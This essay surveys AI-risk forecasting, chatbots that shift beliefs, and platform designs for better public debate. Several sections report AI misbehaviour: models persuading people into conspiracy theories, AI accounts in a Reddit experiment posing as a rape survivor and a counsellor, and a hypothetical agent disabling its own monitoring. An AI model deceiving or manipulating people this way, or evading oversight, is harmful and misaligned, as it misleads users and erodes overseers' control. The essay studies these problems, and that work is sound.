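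LEAP has a broader sample of experts. It launched with 339, including heavily cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. It also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers LEAP's ninth round, held from May 19 to June 10.

Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happened, there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035. They most often expected it to involve cyberattacks or errors that AI had introduced into critical infrastructure.

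These figures would be easy to misquote on social media. A post saying that experts see a 62% chance of an AI catastrophe would be badly misleading, since an accident that killed 50 people would count as one. LEAP defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

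| AI progress up to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert considers this outcome half as likely as the concerned group considered extinction or permanent collapse, which would be far worse. So an "expert estimate" can depend heavily on which experts a researcher invites.

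The public thinks a major harm event is less likely than experts do, but it is also more negative about AI overall. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in the panel's previous round, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The two results are compatible because someone who expects AI to transform society can expect both large benefits and at least one serious disaster.

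A campaign to make the public "more like the experts" would therefore have to raise people's estimates of serious accidents and lower their general pessimism. Experts may also be wrong. The earlier tournament gives some reason to trust them over the public on short-range questions, but none on questions about 2050.

Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether events change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ordinary expert surveys suffer from framing effects, selection bias and anchoring, and that repeated surveys may help separate real changes of mind from noise. LEAP twice asked participants to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts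 and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

The superforecasters therefore moved towards the experts without anyone arranging a debate. News about AI is the most likely reason, although the survey can't prove it. This explanation fits the adversarial collaboration, where some participants changed their estimates because of events outside the project.

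### Whether forecasting makes people more moderate

Forecasting could still improve public argument if practising it made people less rigid. In the best-known test, published in *Cognition*, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her co-authors found that people who actively predicted US domestic events in a two-year tournament had less polarized policy preferences than people who didn't forecast. The forecasters also thought the other side's views were more moderate.

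*Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization*, in the abstract reproduced by Marginal Revolution (2018), attributes the change in participants to tournaments rewarding people for being "flexible belief updaters". Someone who would normally say that a president will either start a ruinous trade war or save the country's factories has to put a probability on each. But people who keep forecasting for two years may have been more flexible than others to begin with, which makes it harder to tell how much the practice changed them.

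The result also doesn't easily apply to AI. Mellers measured policy preferences, not the accuracy of beliefs. In the two projects on existential risk, people spent months forecasting and arguing, and the camps stayed far apart. The camps already included many skilled forecasters, who may have had little left to learn from practice. A trial with ordinary users, some forecasting AI news and others forecasting sport, would be more informative. It could resemble the climate betting study, but without money.

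### Features a platform could borrow

The simplest feature of forecasting tournaments for social media platforms to copy is the stated probability. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that people whose predictions fail can say the event almost happened or will happen eventually. A platform could let users attach a probability, a deadline and a definition to a prediction. "AI might cause a disaster soon" would become "a 15% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people before 2030". Readers would then know what the writer meant, even if they disagreed with the number.

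The platform should collect people's estimates before showing them anyone else's, or early answers could start an information cascade. It could then display the median, given how much the median improved on individual forecasts in the tournament. Short lessons would also help a little. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. But their participants had joined a tournament, and few people scrolling a feed would sit through that much training.

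Public track records are harder to design well. A user could get an almost perfect average score by giving a 1% chance to hundreds of things nobody expects to happen, so a platform would have to compare users on the same questions. It would also have to keep failed predictions visible even if users deleted them.

Luck matters a lot when a record is short. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 70% chance to each of ten unrelated events, while someone who knows nothing says 50% every time. The informed forecaster gets a better Brier score only 65% of the time, ties 20% of the time, and does worse 15% of the time. With 100 events, she does better about 98% of the time, but few users will ever make that many scorable predictions about AI.

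A good record on short-range questions could also give someone undeserved authority on extinction, since the tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and extinction forecasts. Calibration can also vary by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions from four forecasting platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. A fair display would break down a user's record by subject and by how far ahead they were forecasting, and leave it off posts about 2100.

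Cruxes might help most in long arguments. LessWrong users can already label a phrase as a crux, but the adversarial collaboration's method is more demanding. A platform could ask two people who disagree which event in the next few years would change their minds, how likely they think it is, and what they would believe afterwards. Many would find that no near-term event would move them much, and readers would benefit from knowing that before following a 200-comment thread. If one of the events occurred, the platform could show both people the thread again, along with their earlier answers.

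Live debates can also structure disagreement, though less formally. Boeree's *Anti-Debate* describes an event on AI regulation at which Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball first argued normally, then had to make the best case for each other's views, attack their own and look for common ground. Nobody has reported whether it changed what viewers believed or understood. Participants in the adversarial collaboration could already explain their opponents' views but barely changed their own, so such events may do more to help the audience understand the disagreement than to help the speakers resolve it.

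*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of AI bots scored about as well as ten professionals. Platforms that reward track records would therefore also need to know whether a person or an AI made the forecasts.

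## AI models as explainers, annotators and fake participants

A chatbot can explain the evidence on AI risk to one person at a time and answer that person's objections. Researchers have mostly used conspiracy theories to test whether such conversations change beliefs, because the evidence on those theories usually shows whether a change in belief is an improvement.

### How a chatbot talks someone out of a belief

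*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) started this line of research. In its experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. An AI model condensed each description into one sentence, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis covered people who rated theirs at least 50.

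GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then received the person's explanation and rating, and an instruction to persuade them that the theory was wrong. Over three rounds of messages, lasting about eight minutes in all, it responded to the specific evidence the person had given. Afterwards, the person rated the sentence again. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated subject.

Participants' belief in their theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, the drop was still there two months later. These effects equal 1.15 and 0.79 SD, much larger than any achieved by re-ranking a feed, but the comparison is partly misleading because everyone started in the upper half of the scale. Their ratings were therefore close together, and a small spread makes any change look larger in SD. Nearly three-quarters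 of the people who discussed their theory in the first experiment still rated it at 50 or higher afterwards.

*Science* attached a warning to the article in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The main finding still looks sound. In September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction was still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments.

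### Facts do most of the work

People might change their minds because of the evidence, because they trust a machine, or because a patient listener makes them less defensive. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by repeating the procedure and removing one part at a time.

| Version of the treatment | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
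| Standard conversation | 1 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 1 | 13.8 |
| People warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 1 | 9.1 |
| AI told to avoid facts and reasoned arguments | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | 2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 2 | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the treatment. The other versions may still differ somewhat from the standard one, because the experiment would often have missed a difference smaller than six or seven points. In the second experiment, a single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the full effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%.

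Other trials also suggest that the content matters more than the messenger. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people talked to an AI presented as either an AI tool or a human expert, and the label made no significant difference. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Tailoring the reply to people's values worked about as well as tailoring it to their information, and both worked better than just telling them the claim was wrong.

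Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, presented the same arguments about immigration through a chatbot, through people who could earn a $1 bonus for persuading someone, and as plain text. All three reduced polarization by about 10 percentage points. Because all three used the same list of arguments, the chatbot could not benefit much from its main advantage, knowing more than almost any human opponent.

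Walter's chatbot also had a questionable goal. It tried to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale, whichever side they started on, but being in the middle doesn't make a view on AI risk or any other topic more likely to be correct.

The result on single messages is probably the most useful for platforms. They can't easily offer an eight-minute conversation under every misleading post, but they could let readers type in why they believe a claim and give them one specific answer.

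### Breaking news and ordinary research

A chatbot discussing the moon landing can draw on decades of published rebuttals, but on the day after an AI incident it may have only a short company statement and a lot of speculation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of that situation. It studied people who held conspiratorial views about two recent shootings. One experiment, with 472 people, took place 3 to 11 days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other, with 1,042 people, 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

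Talking to the debunking chatbot reduced belief by 7.0 points after the first shooting and 7.5 after the second, compared with an unrelated conversation. It also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot relied less on facts than it does with old conspiracy theories. It more often urged patience, asked people what evidence would change their minds, and recommended credible sources.

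Costello and colleagues also checked whether people became more careful about later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. After a mass shooting at a Michigan church, people in the Kirk experiment who had talked to the chatbot were no less conspiratorial about the shooting than the other participants, although they scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

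"Nobody knows yet" would often be the right answer just after an AI incident too. But the researchers had told the chatbot to reduce suspicion before anyone could be sure what had happened. If an AI company had concealed an incident, a chatbot with the same instruction would make people less likely to suspect the company. A safer instruction would be to explain what is known and what evidence would settle the question.

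Most people who ask a chatbot about politics are looking for information. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,147 people to research two political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and used two topics the participants didn't research as a comparison.

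Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, but only by an average of about 0.1 to 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the other group. One of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes one of the three chatbots in the trial, but results were similar for the other two chatbots.

In further trials with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that telling a chatbot to persuade or flatter users made no detectable difference to their knowledge. The persuasive chatbot may still have left some people worse informed. It argued for a randomly chosen side, so gains in some people's knowledge could have offset losses in others'.

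### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Nobody can mark opinions on policy as true or false, so researchers need another way to judge whether a chatbot's influence is healthy. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing that influence with the effect of deliberative polls. They argue that people who disagree about a policy may still agree that deliberation is a fair way to form an opinion on it.

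Researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, and randomly assigned 4,088 people to a topic and one of six AI models. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the model for about ten minutes, while the rest chatted about travel. For each proposal, they compared the average change in support after these conversations with the average change in the original poll.

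Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This relationship was not detectable among people who had talked about travel. About 44% of the people who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect. A chatbot and a poll's briefing may draw on the same published arguments, and if those arguments are wrong, both will move people's opinions in the wrong direction. Hewitt and colleagues warn that similar changes of opinion can come from very different processes, and they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark.

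Deliberation in the polls had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but talking to a chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap. One likely reason is that a person talking alone to a chatbot doesn't meet anyone from the other party.

### Adding AI's checks to what people already read

Chatbots help only people who choose to ask them something. In December 2025, the research group Forethought proposed tools that would add information to the pages people already read. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) includes these four, with rough costs at the time.

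| Tool | Input | Output | Estimated cost | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes across the web | Any post or article | A short note beside a misleading claim | 1 to 10 cents per tweet | AI systems already write notes on X |
| Rhetoric highlighting | A text and the works it cites | Marks on misleading sentences, with one-line explanations | At least $1 per hour of reading, perhaps hundreds | Early versions of the assessment, but no smooth reading tool |
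| Reliability tracking | A public figure's past statements | Ratings for facts, predictions and promises | Cents to hundreds of dollars per person | Early prototypes |
| Provenance tracing | A claim and its chain of citations | A map back to the original evidence, with a rating for each link | No estimate | Parts are feasible, but there is no complete system |

The estimate for rhetoric highlighting is based on someone reading 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences per page, and a tool that queries a model five times per sentence. At 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) per query, the tool uses 30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens an hour. This is too expensive for most individuals, but readers can share the cost. If 10,000 people read the same article, even $100 of analysis costs each of them one cent.

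Unlike Community Notes, the web-wide system would publish a note once a model predicts that readers with differing views will find it helpful, and collect their actual reactions afterwards. This would make publication faster, which is a real advantage because delay is a serious weakness of Community Notes. But for the first few hours, when most people see a post, nobody would have confirmed that the note was any good.

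Forethought wants rhetoric highlighting to flag emotionally loaded language. That would include some serious writing about AI, because an accurate description of how AI could kill everyone will contain plenty of such language. The proposed button for checking whether a cited paper supports a claim is more promising. Readers could use it to catch someone who quotes "weak plausibility" as evidence that AI is safe.

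When reliability tracking meets a vague claim, Forethought suggests averaging the claim's score across its plausible meanings. Where experts disagree, it suggests labelling the subject controversial or letting users choose which sources to trust. On AI risk, however, letting users choose could give each camp ratings that rank its own people above the other's. The tool would be fairer if it scored only claims for which both camps would accept the same source, such as claims about what a company promised to publish and whether it did.

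Provenance tracing may suit AI risk best. A reader who sees the misleading claim that experts expect an AI catastrophe with 62% probability could follow it back to the definition in the LEAP survey. The main technical danger is that errors accumulate. A model that traces each link correctly 95% of the time would get all five links in a chain right only about 77% of the time.

Of these four ideas, only AI-written notes have substantial results from real use. No published trial seems to have tested whether any of the other three makes people's beliefs more accurate. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from writers becoming more honest because they know readers can check their claims, and a short trial with a few hundred readers would not detect that change.

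### The same persuasion, used for false claims

Chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for or against the theory, and afterwards corrected the false claims people had heard.

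A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version promoted the theories just as readily, with similar results. Compared with people who heard the case against a conspiracy, those who heard the case for one rated the arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more. People's trust in a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to whether it has told them the truth.

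Costello and colleagues also found some reasons for optimism. When they told the model to use only accurate arguments, promoting a conspiracy raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while debunking worked about as well as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. Debunking greatly improved the mock social media posts participants wrote, whereas promoting a conspiracy had little effect on the posts.

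The accuracy rule would help less with AI risk. Under that rule, about 6% of the claims in favour of conspiracies were still plainly false, which may explain part of the remaining 4.6 points. But carefully selected facts can also mislead people, even if they are all true. Without saying anything false, a chatbot could alarm people by describing only tests in which models misbehaved, or reassure them by describing only tests in which models behaved well.

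Candidates for office could use the same technique. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of two candidates before elections in three countries. In Canada, support for Mark Carney was 8.4 percentage points higher among people whose chatbot had argued for him than among those whose chatbot had argued for Pierre Poilievre. In the United States, the difference for Kamala Harris was 3.1 points. The study measured stated intentions right after a conversation that people had agreed to have, so these figures probably overstate what a campaign could achieve.

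Chatbots also make false claims even when nobody is trying to deceive. Costello and colleagues had another AI model check the claims in their conversations. When the chatbot was arguing against a conspiracy theory under the accuracy rule, 4% of its checkable claims were plainly false.

Chatbots could make more mistakes about AI news than about old conspiracy theories, since the first account of an incident may be out of date within days. A chatbot that answers questions about a recent incident should give the date of its source.

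### Fake people in real arguments

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Unlike participants in the trials above, these people didn't know they were taking part in research. Some accounts used invented identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers used another model to guess the person's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them.

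Community members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, members protested, Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish.

The draft's comparison probably exaggerates AI's advantage in argument, because many human comments are hasty, while the AI accounts answered at length and could invent relevant experience. But the experiment showed that AI accounts can take part in a moderated debate for months without being exposed. A false biography is harder to check than a false statistic, and people are reluctant to challenge someone who says they have suffered.

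Someone with many such accounts could also fake a consensus. In Zollman's voting model, two accounts would be enough if they voted first. Real threads are harder to manipulate, but a few dozen fake machine-learning engineers who all dismiss a safety warning, or all endorse it, could easily make a fringe view look like professional opinion. Readers who know that fakes are common may also dismiss anyone they disagree with as a bot, including real engineers.

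A common response to fake participants is proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a real, unique person without revealing who they are. An issuer first checks that someone is a person who has not already enrolled, for example by inspecting a passport or scanning an iris, and gives them a digital credential. When they join a platform, their phone proves that they hold a valid credential and produces a code that is always the same for that person on that platform. If they try to open a second account, the platform receives the same code. Other platforms receive different codes, so companies can't use them to track people from site to site.

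This would make large numbers of fake accounts much more expensive, because their owner would have to buy or rent credentials from real people. It would not stop a verified person from posting AI-written text, so the Zurich team could still have run one account per researcher. Many people also have good reasons not to enroll. For example, an AI company employee who wants to describe a safety problem anonymously may not trust the issuer to keep their identity secret.

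A platform could reduce that drawback by letting anyone post but counting only verified people's votes and ratings, which are the signals most useful for faking a consensus. It would still matter who does the verifying. World, one of the best-known iris-scanning projects, was co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI, so OpenAI's critics might have to rely on his project to prove they are human.

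### When an AI company's model explains AI risk

When people ask a chatbot whether AI is dangerous, the chatbot usually comes from a company with a financial stake in the answer. The company may want to play down the danger to avoid regulation. It may also gain from exaggerating the danger, since a dangerous model sounds powerful and strict rules can be harder on smaller rivals. The chatbot's answers could be slanted without anyone intending it, because the model may have learned from its maker's own account of events.

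Forethought proposes a "flip test" for this kind of loyalty. A tester gives a model two scenarios that are identical except for swapped company names, then compares its answers. Suppose company A's model rates the seriousness of an incident in which an AI agent disabled its own monitoring. It gives the incident 5 out of 10 when the report names A, but 7 when the report names a rival, B. If B's model also rates the A version one point lower, then one point of the gap may come from A having a better reputation, and only the other point is evidence of loyalty.

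No published flip test seems to have covered questions about AI risk. *DeliberationBench* is the closest, because half of its topics concern AI chatbots and its six models come from six companies. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the models' effects on people's opinions, so there was no sign of one company's model shifting users' opinions in its own direction.

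That result can't rule out a slant that all the companies share. The standard of comparison doesn't help either, because the poll results on chatbots come from the 2023 forum that Meta ran with Stanford. A flip test between AI companies would also miss a shared slant. Questions with known answers would reveal more. Testers could ask every model what the median LEAP expert estimated, or what an independent report concluded about an incident. If most of the models' mistakes were reassuring, that would suggest a slant towards the industry, whatever its cause.

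Telling users about the conflict of interest is an obvious remedy, but it can also make a model less able to correct their misconceptions. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning included a photograph of Altman with a politician from that party.

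Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest warning, so that warning reduced the chatbot's influence by 28%. People who saw it also wrote and argued more. But ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists and had been instructed to be truthful, so judged by that consensus, the warning left people with less accurate beliefs than no warning did.

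A warning that an AI company profits from AI might also make users discount accurate information, although it would at least be relevant to the topic. The warning could do less damage if the chatbot also linked to the original test report and to an answer from a rival company's model, so that users could check more than the company's motives. A trial could compare the warning with and without these links, using a mixture of accurate and slanted answers, and measure whether people learned to tell them apart.
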